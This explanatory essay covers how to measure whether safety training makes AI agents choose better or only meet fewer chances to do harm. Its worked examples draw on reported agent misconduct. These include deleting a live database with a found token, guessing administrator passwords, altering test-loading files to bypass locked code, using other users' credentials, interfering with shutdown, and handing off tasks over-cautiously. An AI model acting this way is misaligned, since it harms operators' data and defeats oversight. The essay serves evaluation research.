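# Does Safety Training Make AI Agents Choose Better or Only Meet Fewer Chances to Do Harm?

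## What an incident rate combines

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts on a computer as well as answering questions. The model receives a task in plain language, picks an action such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and picks the next action. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of perceiving, deciding and acting, in which the agent works from a running record of the task so far. The agent acts through tools, such as a command line, a mail account or a database connection. An *episode* is one run on one task, from the instruction until the agent stops.

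Agents sometimes do harm during ordinary work, and developers train them not to. They can test that training by counting harmful episodes before and after it. The count may fall because the agent has become better at declining harmful actions, has had fewer chances to take one, or has done less work.

Safety training is part of *post-training*, which shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce example answers or episodes that show the conduct its developers want. In preference training, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and the training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) lists among the early methods of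 safety alignment. Reinforcement learning in general lets the model attempt a task, scores the result and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers also use it on coding agents, rewarding them when their code passes the task's tests. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suspect that this reward is why agents keep working after a task has become impossible, though their experiments compare eight finished models and do not vary the training.

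### What counts as an incident

A case from April 2026 illustrates the harm at issue. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command to its hosting provider, Railway. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an API token, a string that works as a password for programs. Railway later recovered the data. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as writing that the company had made the token for adding and removing web domains, and that nobody there knew it could also delete live data.

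Researchers define an incident differently. Ying and colleagues count only unauthorised actions that change something outside the agent, so an attempt that the system blocks does not qualify. Chen and colleagues count the request itself, so an agent that guesses an administrator's password and fails has still made an unsafe request. Under *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), a review protocol for agents that develop machine-learning models on physics data, reviewers record denied attempts and successful use as different events. Security analysts using the FAIR method, which *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes to build on, similarly distinguish threat events from the subset that end in a loss.

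Any of these rules can work if the same one applies before and after training. The simplest here is to count an episode as an incident if the agent takes the harmful or unauthorised action, and to record failed attempts separately. The *incident rate* is the share of episodes that are incidents.

A rate also requires a known number of episodes to divide by, which public lists of AI failures lack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues 487 cases, of which 184 (38%) involved actual harm. That share mostly reflects how the cases came to light. Security disclosures and research demonstrations supplied 285 of the cases but only 5 of those involving actual harm, so a year with more published research would lower the percentage even if agents behaved the same.

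### Opportunity and propensity

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a test that fails because the practice database on the developer's machine is out of date. A file in the project contains the password to the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent could fix the problem properly by rebuilding the practice database. It could also, without authorisation, log in to the production database and change things there until the test passes.

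An *opportunity* is a point in an episode at which the agent could carry out the harmful action. Ying and colleagues formally define an unsafe opportunity as one where the agent can execute at least one action its operator has not authorised. They also require that the agent still have a safe way to finish the task, so that it is never forced to take an unauthorised action. In the example, the opportunity begins when the agent can see the password and has a working connection to production.

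Two quantities follow. The *opportunity rate*, q, is the share of episodes that contain an opportunity. The *conditional propensity*, p, is the probability that the agent takes the harmful action given an opportunity. When an episode has at most one opportunity,

incident rate = q × p.

An experiment by Ying and colleagues shows that the opportunity to do harm can change separately from p, the probability that an agent takes the opportunity. They ran five models through 1,200 simulated office and engineering episodes, and in half of them no unauthorised action was executable. Incidents occurred in none of those 600 episodes, which is close to true by definition, and in 32.2% of the other 600. A comparison within the second group is more informative, because every episode in it offered an opportunity. Agents took the unauthorised action in 9.3% of episodes when their instructions still spelled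 out what was off limits, and in 55% when an automatic summary of the earlier work had dropped those limits, an almost sixfold rise in p.

So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, come closest to measuring the whole product. They studied agents that serve many users from one shared memory, in a simulated world of 99 people with accounts on shopping, mail and payment apps. An agent working for Bob may find Alice's password among its notes. The researchers write the rate of harm as three factors multiplied together:

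Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use | exposure) × Pr(account change | use).

Exposure means that another user's credential has reached the agent's prompt, so the first two factors are the same as q and p. The last factor is whether using the credential changed anything in the victim's account. In the main configuration, the memory exposed another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required, and for at least one app in almost every task. Yet the model DeepSeek Flash used one of these credentials in 0 of 60 runs with one style of note, and in 3 of 60 with another. Equating exposure with harm would have led to rating this system as very dangerous.

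The same model, DeepSeek Flash, did much worse in a stress test where the researchers replaced the user's own credential for one app with a single foreign one, worded as if it belonged to the user. DeepSeek Flash used the foreign credential in 31 of 35 runs, and the six other models used it in 28 to 33. So p is an average over the situations an agent encounters, and comparing the p of two agents makes sense only if those situations match.

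The simple product no longer applies when an episode has several opportunities for harm, as long episodes can. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a standard formula, 1 − (1 − h)^T, for the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps, where h is the chance of a harmful action at each step. The same formula works if T counts opportunities instead of steps. An agent that takes the harmful action at 10% of opportunities causes an incident in about 27% of episodes with three independent opportunities.

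### Presented and created opportunities

Some opportunities, here called *presented* opportunities, reach the agent whatever it does. In So and colleagues' experiments, the foreign password is in the prompt before the agent's first action. In Ying and colleagues' simulations, the unauthorised tool appears once the agent has completed the normal earlier steps, so an agent that does the job properly still meets it.

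Other opportunities exist only because of steps the agent chose. For example, the agent may search the disk for credentials, or study the script that grades its work and find a way to pass without making the repair. These are *created* opportunities, and the steps that lead to them are *opportunity-seeking*, whether or not the agent intends harm. As a rough test, an opportunity is created if another competent agent, doing the same task in the ordinary way, would not have met it.

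Chen and colleagues gave agents solvable code repairs and then broke the environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only and owned by an administrator. Some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or altered the files that load the tests so that substitute code ran in place of the locked source. When only outside help could clear the block and agents had no dedicated tool for asking for it, Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such request in 18% of runs, and three other models did so in 3% to 4%.

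Real cases can be hard to sort. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the PocketOS agent found the token by searching through unrelated files. If so, the agent created the opportunity by searching, but it could do so only because the company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

An agent can make created opportunities rarer by doing the same task differently, but it cannot do this with presented opportunities. A presented opportunity disappears if the operator changes the environment or the agent does not do the task.

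When a study leaves the agent to find the temptation by itself, the incident rate mixes q with p. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions, had a second model continue them, and arranged for the agent's own credential to fail while a colleague's valid one lay in a nearby file. Three models each used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of 100 runs. But in some runs, the agent never issued a command that would have revealed the credential. A model that used it in only 1 run may therefore be scrupulous, or may rarely have looked.

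### Restraint, route avoidance and task avoidance

The agent fixing the test can stay out of production in three ways.

The agent may open the settings file, see the production password, leave it alone and rebuild the practice database. This is *restraint*, because the agent had an opportunity to do harm and declined it. Across many episodes, restraint means a lower p in the same situations.

The agent may instead read the error message, infer that the practice database is out of date, and run the project's own rebuild script without opening the settings file. The test passes, and the agent never sees the password. This is *route avoidance*, which lowers q while the agent still completes the task.

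The agent may also announce that database problems are too risky to touch, or stall until its budget runs out. This *task avoidance* also lowers q, but leaves the repair undone. Chen and colleagues recorded a mild form after they gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a human. In ten runs, an agent handed the problem over before writing anything, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, and all ten repairs failed. Asking for help is the right response when the source folder really is locked. Distinguishing sensible stops from over-cautious ones is a separate measurement problem.

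An incident count can leave out a lot. Suppose that before safety training an agent runs 1,000 episodes, has an opportunity to do harm in 200 of them, and causes 20 incidents. Three training methods then produce three new agents, and each runs the same 1,000 tasks.

| Agent | Episodes with an opportunity | q | p | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20% | 10% | 20 | 2% |
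| A | 200 | 20% | 2% | 4 | 0.4% |
| B | 40 | 4% | 10% | 4 | 0.4% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 4% | 4 | 0.4% |

Every method has cut incidents by 80%, so the incident column alone doesn't distinguish the agents. Agent A meets as many opportunities as before and declines nearly all of them. Agent B gets the password less often, but once it has it, it is exactly as likely to use it as the untrained agent was. Agent C has changed in both respects, and dividing its improvement between them takes a separate calculation.

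If the operator changed the test software so that the error message printed the production password, every episode would contain an opportunity. If each agent's p stayed the same, 1,000 episodes would produce 20 incidents from A, 40 from C and 100 from B. B's total would match the number expected from the agent with no safety training. Whether p would stay the same is an empirical question.

The table still doesn't show why Agent B met 160 fewer opportunities to do harm than its predecessor. It may have found better routes through those tasks, or it may have refused them, and only a count of finished tasks can show which.

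### Two hard cases

Under the definitions above, an agent that looks for a password, finds one and does not use it has created an opportunity without causing an incident. That is the correct way to count the episode, but it can make p misleading on its own. An agent that hunted down the production password in all 1,000 episodes and used it in 4 would have a p of 0.4%, a fifth of agent A's, yet few operators would prefer it. An agent can have a low p because it often seeks out opportunities that it doesn't act on, which is a reason to report q as well.

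The search itself may also count as an incident. Chen and colleagues classify any attempt to read protected credentials as unsafe. Lim and Neo had their judge, a language model that reads the transcripts, decide whether the agent acted under the colleague's identity. Both choices are defensible, but the same episode can be an incident under one and an instance of restraint under the other. Researchers therefore need to define the harmful action before they count anything. If the harmful action is reading the file, the opportunity begins earlier, when the agent is able to open it.

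The other hard case is an agent that sees the password and leaves it alone because it does not know how to connect to the production database. This agent has no opportunity, even though its behavior looks like restraint, because an opportunity requires that the agent *could* carry out the action. Its inability is therefore counted in q. When the agent's skills improve, episodes that held no opportunity begin to hold one, and incidents can rise with no change in what the agent is disposed to do.

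Researchers who measure AI behaviour make the same distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that using both improves predictions of performance.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues give every model a simulated tool that performs the harmful action, so that a model can't avoid harm merely because it lacks the skill. They also provide a safe tool that is supposed to achieve the same end. The instructions explain what each tool does and warn against the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors while pressure builds, for example from a deadline. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8%, but in 59.3% when the same tool, with the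 same warnings, had a harmless-sounding name. These are 2025 models in scenarios built to strain them, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. The test is also limited because picking a ready-made tool is easier than carrying out a long harmful plan unaided.

Failed attempts in ordinary logs also help distinguish restraint from a lack of opportunity. An agent that tries and fails to guess an administrator's password lacked the means to get in, but it hardly showed restraint. If an agent never tries, it remains unclear whether it chose not to or had no opportunity.

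Even when an agent certainly has the skill, its restraint does not show why it held back. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others do. The model may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may only be less inclined to meddle with procedures people set up. Either explanation would account for the same low rate in shutdown tests, but the two predict different behaviour when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure.

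## How to divide a fall in incidents between fewer opportunities and better choices

Safety training cut agent C's opportunities from 200 to 100 and its p from 10% to 4%, so incidents fell from 20 to 4. We can use different rules to divide the 16 prevented incidents between fewer opportunities and better choices (the lower p), and the split depends on the rule. The usual rules can give a badly wrong split if the agent meets different kinds of opportunity after training.

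### Splitting the difference

Suppose the agent's choices change first. Acting on 4% of the original 200 opportunities instead of 10% prevents 12 incidents. Removing 100 opportunities then prevents only 4 more, since the agent would have acted on 4% of those. If the opportunities change first, removing 100 of them prevents 10 incidents, and better choices at the other 100 prevent 6. Better choices therefore account for 12 of the 16 prevented incidents in the first order and 6 in the second. The same training causes both changes, so neither order is the correct one.

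Economists face this problem when they divide a wage gap between differences in workers' characteristics and discrimination. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, writes out both orders for the standard method and recommends a version that keeps the joint effect as a separate term. Naszodi compares a joint effect to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it makes little sense to credit the drink to whichever was added second. For agent C, better choices alone would have prevented 12 incidents and fewer opportunities alone 10. These add up to 22, which is 6 more than the actual fall, because the two changes overlap.

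How the joint term is assigned can change the sign of an estimated effect. In Naszodi's data on Romanian couples between 1977 and 1992, assigning it to people's preferences changed the estimated effect of those preferences from negative to positive. This can't happen with a simple product such as q × p. If p has fallen, better choices get a positive share whichever factor is changed first, and the order affects only the size of that share.

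A common solution is to average the two orders. Kitagawa published the formula in 1955 for comparing the overall rates of two populations with different age structures, according to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods. With the subscript 0 for before training and 1 for after, and only one kind of opportunity, it becomes:

prevented by better choices = (p₀ − p₁) × (q₀ + q₁)/2

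prevented by fewer opportunities = (q₀ − q₁) × (p₀ + p₁)/2

For agent C, the fall of 6 percentage points in p across an average of 150 opportunities accounts for 9 fewer incidents. The loss of 100 opportunities at an average p of 7% accounts for the other 7. The formula divides the overlap of 6 incidents equally, on the assumption that neither order deserves priority.

Another method works with proportional changes. If I is the incident rate, then:

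share due to better choices = ln(p₀/p₁) / ln(I₀/I₁)

share due to fewer opportunities = ln(q₀/q₁) / ln(I₀/I₁)

Agent C's p fell by a factor of 2.5 and its q by a factor of 2, so its incident rate fell by a factor of 5. Better choices (the fall in p) account for 57% of the drop, or about 9.1 incidents, and fewer opportunities (the fall in q) account for 43%, or about 6.9. This method assumes that going from 20% to 10% is as large a change as going from 2% to 1%, because both are halvings. Järviniemi and colleagues take a similar view of propensities and measure changes in odds, because a rise from 1% to 5% seems to them much more significant than one from 50% to 54%.

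Energy researchers use both methods to explain changes in emissions. De Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, applied them to Dutch carbon dioxide emissions with five contributing factors, and the two methods gave very similar results. The choice between them also makes little difference for agent C.

The choice of formula matters more when an agent causes no incidents after training, which is common in safety tests. Suppose agent C had never taken the harmful action in its 100 opportunities. Under Kitagawa's formula, better choices would account for 15 of the 20 prevented incidents. The logarithmic formula would require dividing by zero. De Boer notes that analysts can replace a zero with a very small positive number, but the answer then depends on the number. Better choices account for 91% of the fall if the analyst enters a p of 0.01%, and 94% with 0.0001%. Kitagawa's formula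 is therefore the safer default.

An evaluator can also report the ratios instead of dividing the fall between the two causes. Agent C's p fell to 0.4 of its old value and its q to 0.5, so its incident rate fell to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of its old value. This method needs no convention about order or overlap, though it shares the other weakness of these formulas.

### When the opportunities are not alike

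All these calculations treat opportunities as interchangeable. Suppose instead that the 200 opportunities before training were of two kinds. In 100 tempting ones, the agent's own login had just failed and someone else's password was visible. In the other 100, the mild ones, the password was also visible but everything was working. The agent took the harmful action in 18% of the tempting opportunities and 2% of the mild ones.

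Safety training then teaches the agent a way of working that never leads to the tempting situations. It changes nothing else, so at any given opportunity the agent would do exactly what it would have done before the training.

| | Tempting opportunities | Mild opportunities | Overall p | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 10% | 20 |
| After training | 0 | 100 | 2% | 2 |

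The overall p has fallen from 10% to 2% although no choice has changed, so better choices account for none of the 18 prevented incidents. An evaluator who sees only the totals and applies Kitagawa's formula will credit better choices with 12. The logarithmic formula gives 12.6. Taking the changes in order gives 16 if choices come first and 8 if opportunities do.

The error can also hide a real improvement. Suppose training halves p for both kinds of opportunity, to 9% and 1%, and also teaches the agent to avoid the mild ones. Only tempting opportunities remain, so the overall p is 9%, barely below the original 10%.

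The almost sixfold rise that Ying and colleagues found after summaries left out the rules suggests that opportunities can differ this much in practice. An agent whose new habits kept those rules in its record would have a much lower p even if it were no better at resisting temptation.

Kitagawa's full formula offers a partial remedy. It compares the rates within each age group and sums the results, and an evaluator can do the same with kinds of opportunity. For the mild ones, p is 2% before and after, so the formula attributes none of the fall to better choices. For the tempting ones, the formula requires the new agent's p, but the new agent never met a tempting opportunity. If its p there would still be 18%, better choices explain none of the fall, whereas if it would be zero, the formula attributes 9 of the 18 avoided incidents to them. The logs are the same in both cases, so better records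 help only with the kinds of opportunity that the agent still meets, and only if the evaluator knows which features make an opportunity tempting.

### Why running both agents on the same tasks is not enough

Giving both agents the same 1,000 tasks makes a comparison of their incident rates fair, but not a comparison of p, because p covers only the episodes that contain an opportunity, and training affects which episodes those are.

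*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* recounts an example that Simpson gave in 1951. A baby playing with a pack of cards prefers the red cards and the court cards, so those get dirtier. In the whole pack, colour is unrelated to whether a card is a court card. Within the dirty cards, and within the clean ones, the two are related, because both affect how dirty a card gets. Simpson's lesson was that one may compare like with like on the causes of a treatment but not on its effects. Training affects whether an episode contains an opportunity, just as colour affects how dirty a card gets.

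Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, finds this problem in tests of agents that can look up reusable instructions, called skills. Cho and Park found that an agent did better on tasks where it fetched a skill than on tasks where it didn't. But on the tasks where it fetched one, it did worse than it did on the same tasks with skills switched off. Both results can hold because the agent's own choices sorted the tasks into groups that differed substantially in difficulty. Zhang concludes that pairing runs on the same task doesn't isolate the effect of something the agent triggers during the run. This also applies to opportunities for harm that the agent creates.

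### Comparing episodes where both agents meet an opportunity

Medical trials have a version of this problem. A trial may measure patients' quality of life two years after treatment, but it can do so only for survivors, and the treatment affects who survives. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed a general framework for such comparisons in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*.

Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates this with invented numbers. With the drug, 60% of patients survive, and their quality of life averages 700. Without it, 40% survive and average 750, so the drug appears to make survivors slightly worse off. But 20% of patients would survive either way, and the drug raises their average from 700 to 900. The drug also saves a sicker 40% of patients, whose average of 600 pulls down the treated average. Another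 20% would survive only without the drug, and they raise the untreated average because they average 800.

The remedy is to group patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) explains that this grouping is legitimate because it doesn't depend on which treatment a patient actually receives. Observed survival can depend on the treatment received, so grouping by it is not legitimate.

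Applied to agents, principal stratification sorts episodes into four groups according to which agents would meet an opportunity: both the old agent (before safety training) and the new one (after it), only the old one, only the new one, or neither. The effect of training on choices is the difference in p between the two agents within the group where both would meet an opportunity. In the tempting-and-mild example, this group is the 100 mild episodes. Both agents have a p of 2% there, which correctly shows no improvement.

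It is hard to tell which episodes belong to which group. Doctors see only one of the two outcomes for each patient. An evaluator can run both agents on the same task, but each agent's behavior varies from run to run. If each agent meets an opportunity in half of its runs on some task, the share of paired runs in which both do could be anything from zero to a half, depending on how the random choices in the two runs are related. Evaluators can pair runs that use the same random seed (the number used to generate the model's random choices), but as Zhang points out, those runs need not be similar.

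Analysts therefore rely on assumptions such as *monotonicity*, which means that the treatment never affects the intermediate outcome in the unexpected direction. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that telecare never shortens a patient's survival. For agents, the equivalent is that safety training never leads an agent to an opportunity for harm that it would otherwise have missed. The agent would then have met every opportunity that the trained agent meets even without the training. This assumption is doubtful for an agent that has learned to check its permissions before acting, because the check may lead it to a file containing a password.

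Another assumption is *principal ignorability*, which here means that, among episodes that look alike in the evaluator's records, the old agent is as likely to do harm at opportunities the new agent would have avoided as at those it would also have met. The example violates this unless the records distinguish tempting opportunities from mild ones. *Beyond principal ignorability* (2026) considers an unrecorded characteristic that affects both the grouping and the outcome, and develops bounds on the answer. A range is more honest than a single figure if the evaluator suspects that the logs don't record how tempting each opportunity was.

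*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that principal stratification describes an unknown subset of the population, which may be small or empty, and relies on assumptions that no real experiment could refute. For agents, the method also gives no value for the new agent's behaviour at the tempting opportunities, because the new agent never reaches them. An operator who is about to change the environment may want to know how the agent would behave if it did.

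### Direct and indirect effects

Another approach is to ask how much of training's effect comes from fewer opportunities. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised this kind of question in 1992. An example is how much of the reduction in heart attacks from quitting smoking does not come through its effect on high blood pressure. They called this part the pure direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it the *natural direct effect*.

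*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which cause clots, so a comparison of women who take it with women who don't mixes a harmful direct effect with a protective indirect one. Safety training can likewise affect incidents directly, by changing what the agent does when it has an opportunity to do harm, and indirectly, by changing which opportunities arise.

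Pearl distinguishes two ways to isolate the direct part. One is the *controlled direct effect*, which is measured with the intermediate factor held at a level the researcher picks. A fixed-opportunity test measures this for agents by putting the old and new agents in the same situation with the harmful action available. The result depends on the situation. If training improved an agent's choices only when opportunities were tempting, a test that used only mildly tempting ones would show no effect.

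The *natural direct effect* instead leaves the intermediate factor as it would have been without the treatment. For an agent, it is the change in incidents if the new agent made the decisions at the opportunities the old agent would have reached. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if the old agent made the decisions at the opportunities the new agent would have reached. An evaluator wants these two quantities in order to divide an observed fall between better choices and fewer opportunities.

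These effects are hard to measure in people. Pearl observes that a trial would have to test the same group both with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. Researchers can estimate the effects from separate groups if they assume that, after adjusting for recorded background characteristics, nothing else influences both the intermediate factor and the response to it. In the agent example, if the vagueness of a task description went unrecorded, it might break this assumption by making the agent more likely to find the password and more likely to use it once found.

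*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) says that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone explains how to carry out the intervention. For software agents, an evaluator can carry it out by saving the state of the environment and running a different agent from that point.

### The handover test

In a *handover test*, one agent runs until it reaches an opportunity to do harm, and another takes over from there. The evaluator runs the old agent until an opportunity begins, then saves the episode record, the files and the state of the tools. The old agent continues from one copy of this saved state and the new agent from another. The evaluator does the same with opportunities that the new agent reaches. Episodes that never reach an opportunity count as having no incident.

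The expected incidents per 1,000 tasks in the tempting-and-mild example are:

| | Old agent decides | New agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent works up to the opportunity** | 20 | 20 |
| **New agent works up to the opportunity** | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary before-and-after testing gives only the top-left and bottom-right figures, and the handover test adds the other two. In the top row, replacing the old decision-maker with the new one prevents no incidents, so the natural direct effect is zero. In the left column, keeping the old decision-maker but giving it the new agent's opportunities prevents 18 incidents, so the whole improvement is indirect and comes from fewer opportunities.

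A different new agent might also avoid every tempting opportunity but act on only 3% of them if it met them. Its ordinary logs would show the same 100 mild opportunities and 2 incidents, but the top-right figure in the handover test would be 5 instead of 20. This agent has learned restraint in tempting situations as well as how to avoid them, and no analysis of the ordinary logs could have revealed that restraint.

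The test doesn't remove the problem of order. If agent C's opportunities were all alike, its table would have 20 and 8 in the top row and 10 and 4 in the bottom row. Changing the decision-maker would then prevent 12 incidents in the top row but only 6 in the bottom row. Pearl explains this by proving that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. For agent C, the indirect effect is −10. Going back from the new decision-maker to the old one, at the new agent's opportunities, adds 6 incidents, so the total effect is −10 − 6 = −16. Averaging the two rows attributes 9 of the prevented incidents to choices, as Kitagawa's formula does, but the evaluator has now measured the figures that the formula takes from an assumption.

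The handover also makes the assumption about hidden influences easier to satisfy. A language-model agent bases its decisions on its working record and what its tools return. If the saved copy includes all of this, whichever agent takes over inherits influences such as a vague task description or a failed login. The remaining practical question is whether the copy is complete.

Researchers already use parts of this design. Zhang lists branching from a common recorded state as one way to pair agent runs, alongside independent runs and runs that share a random seed. Lim and Neo started their continuation audits from recorded work, but they compared different models rather than one model before and after safety training. A handover test would need both versions of the model, and developers often publish only the later one.

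### Where a handover can mislead

The agent that takes over reads another agent's record, and may continue in the same manner or treat the earlier steps as already approved. If the record includes the first agent's reasoning, and that ends with a plan to use the password, the second agent starts with that plan. Handing over earlier avoids this, but then the second agent does some of the work that leads to the opportunity, so the test no longer separates the two stages cleanly. Rewriting the record in a neutral style is also risky, given how much the summaries in Ying and colleagues' experiments changed behaviour.

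The evaluator can restart the old agent from its own saved opportunities and check that it causes about as many incidents as it did in uninterrupted runs. A clear difference would mean that the restart itself affects behaviour. The evaluator should use restarts for all four cells of the table, so that any such effect is at least present throughout. Giving both versions a record from a third agent can help show whether one reacts more strongly to an unfamiliar style.

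Long episodes raise a further problem because, after the first opportunity, the agent that took over also determines which later opportunities arise. An evaluator can deal with this by scoring only the decision at the saved opportunity, within a number of steps fixed in advance, and treating later opportunities as separate starting points.

Evaluators can't return some environments to an earlier state. They can copy a project folder or a test database, but not a colleague's reply to an email, a live website or a login code that expires after a minute. The PocketOS deletion happened at an outside hosting provider, so restarting from the same state would have required simulating that provider's service. Simulation makes the test repeatable but somewhat less realistic, and an agent may act differently if it notices that the service is artificial.

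Small numbers are a problem for every method here. Agent C took the harmful action at 4 of its 100 opportunities after training. The usual 95% confidence interval for its true p runs from about 1% to 10%, and the old agent's p was 10%. On these data alone, it is hard to be sure that the agent's choices improved at all, let alone that better choices prevented 9 incidents rather than 7.

Restarts help here because the evaluator can repeat each decision. Running 20 continuations from each of 100 saved opportunities gives 2,000 decisions, of which about 80 would be harmful if p is 4%. These are less informative than decisions from 2,000 different opportunities, since all 20 continuations from one opportunity may reflect the same peculiarity. The evaluator should therefore calculate the uncertainty from the variation between opportunities.

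When incidents are rare, researchers are also tempted to look for situations that produce them. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to modify the environments to elicit it. They warn that if researchers adjust one condition until harm appears and then compare it with another, the second is likely to show a lower rate by chance alone. To reduce this risk, they tried out changes on randomly chosen conditions and models.

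A handover test has the same problem if the evaluator starts only from episodes that ended in an incident. In the tempting-and-mild example, 18 of the old agent's 20 incidents came from tempting opportunities and 2 from mild ones. If the old agent ran again from just before each of those incidents, we would expect it to cause only about 3, because it usually declines even tempting opportunities. An evaluator who ran only the new agent from those points might see 3 incidents instead of 20 and credit the training, even though the old agent would have shown the same drop. The saved opportunities should be a random sample that includes those the agent declined.

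### What an evaluator has to record

The evaluator has to define in advance both the harmful action and the event that opens an opportunity for it. Zhang shows how much can depend on such definitions in tests of skills. An agent may see a skill listed, request it, receive it, load it or follow it, and a different group of runs reaches each event. With a password, the agent may similarly see the name of the file containing it, open the file, have the password in its record, try it and log in.

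Zhang also borrows a requirement from ICH E9(R1), a clinical trial guideline, that researchers state how they will handle events that interrupt the intended treatment. For agents, these events include crashes and exhausted budgets. Dropping such episodes from only one agent's results can make q appear to change.

The minimum record for an attribution is then:

- every episode started, with its task, agent version, permissions and step limit, and how it ended, including refusals and crashes;
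- every opportunity, whether or not the agent acted on it, with the step at which it began and whether it was presented or created;
- what the agent did at each opportunity, with failed attempts separate from completed actions;
- features of the situation before the decision, such as whether a safe way to finish remained, whether the agent's own access had failed and whether the rules were still in its record;
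- the number of runs per task, the sampling settings and how the evaluator paired the runs;
- for a handover test, a restorable copy of the record, files, permissions and tool state at the start of each sampled opportunity.

The evaluator has to detect opportunities independently of what the agent does with them. If a monitor registers a password only when the agent uses it, every recorded opportunity is an incident, and p is 100% for any agent, however restrained. In a test environment, the evaluator can plant the password and log each time its text enters the agent's record. In ordinary use, nobody has a full list of the passwords, permissions and unsecured systems an agent might come across, so the evaluator will probably count too few opportunities and overestimate p.

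## How training can teach avoidance or restraint

Suppose a developer penalises a coding agent whenever an episode includes an unauthorised login to the production database. In each of these episodes, the agent opened a settings file containing the password and later used it to log in. The penalty covers the whole episode, so it doesn't identify which step was wrong. The agent may learn not to open the file, which lowers q, or not to use the password after finding it, which lowers p. It may also learn both.

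Training on preferences between whole episodes can also teach either avoidance or restraint. If a judge prefers an episode in which the agent never logs in, training makes every step of that episode more likely relative to the steps of the rejected one. The agent may learn avoidance if it never opened the file with the password in the preferred episode, and restraint if it opened the file but didn't use the password.

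### One score for many steps

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the final outcome as a coarse, delayed signal for many intermediate actions that contribute to it very unequally.

Much recent work on training agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt receives credit based on how its reward compares with the group's average. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote during an attempt receives the same credit. When an attempt is penalized for an incident, GRPO therefore penalizes opening the file as much as using the password.

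Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, measured how well training methods find the decisive mistake in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A language model marked the decisive wrong step in each failed episode, and the researchers checked how heavily each method penalised that step compared with the others. A method scores 1 if it always penalises the decisive step most, and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. Random ranking scored 0.266, and GiGPO, which compares different actions taken from the same state, scored only 0.303. The researchers' own method has the agent diagnose its errors after each episode, checks the diagnosis against the record, and estimates from task outcomes how damaging each kind of error is. It scored 0.494. These were task errors, not safety violations, but an agent's harmful step could be just as hard to locate.

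### A two-step illustration

A small model with invented numbers shows how one penalty can affect both steps. The agent enters a risky situation, such as opening the settings file, with probability q. Entering gains it v, because the file makes the job easier. Once there, it does harm with probability p, at a net penalty of d. The expected reward is:

q(v − pd)

Training adjusts each probability through its logit, ln(q/(1 − q)) for entry and ln(p/(1 − p)) for the choice. A small change in the entry logit changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, and the same rule holds for p. The gradients, meaning the rates at which expected reward changes with each logit, are therefore:

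entry: q(1 − q)(v − pd)

harmful choice: −qp(1 − p)d

When q = 0.2, p = 0.1, v = 0.1 and d = 5, the gradient is −0.064 for entry and −0.09 for the harmful choice. Both are negative, so training initially makes the agent less likely to enter and less likely to do harm once inside.

The next table shows how single episodes create these pressures. Whole-episode credit is the episode's reward minus the average reward of −0.08. Step-level credit is the change in expected reward that each step causes.

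| Episode | Share | Reward | Whole-episode credit, given to both steps | Step credit for entering or staying out | Step credit for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 80% | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 | none |
| Enters, declines | 18% | +0.1 | +0.18 | −0.32 | +0.5 |
| Enters, does harm | 2% | −4.9 | −4.82 | −0.32 | −4.5 |

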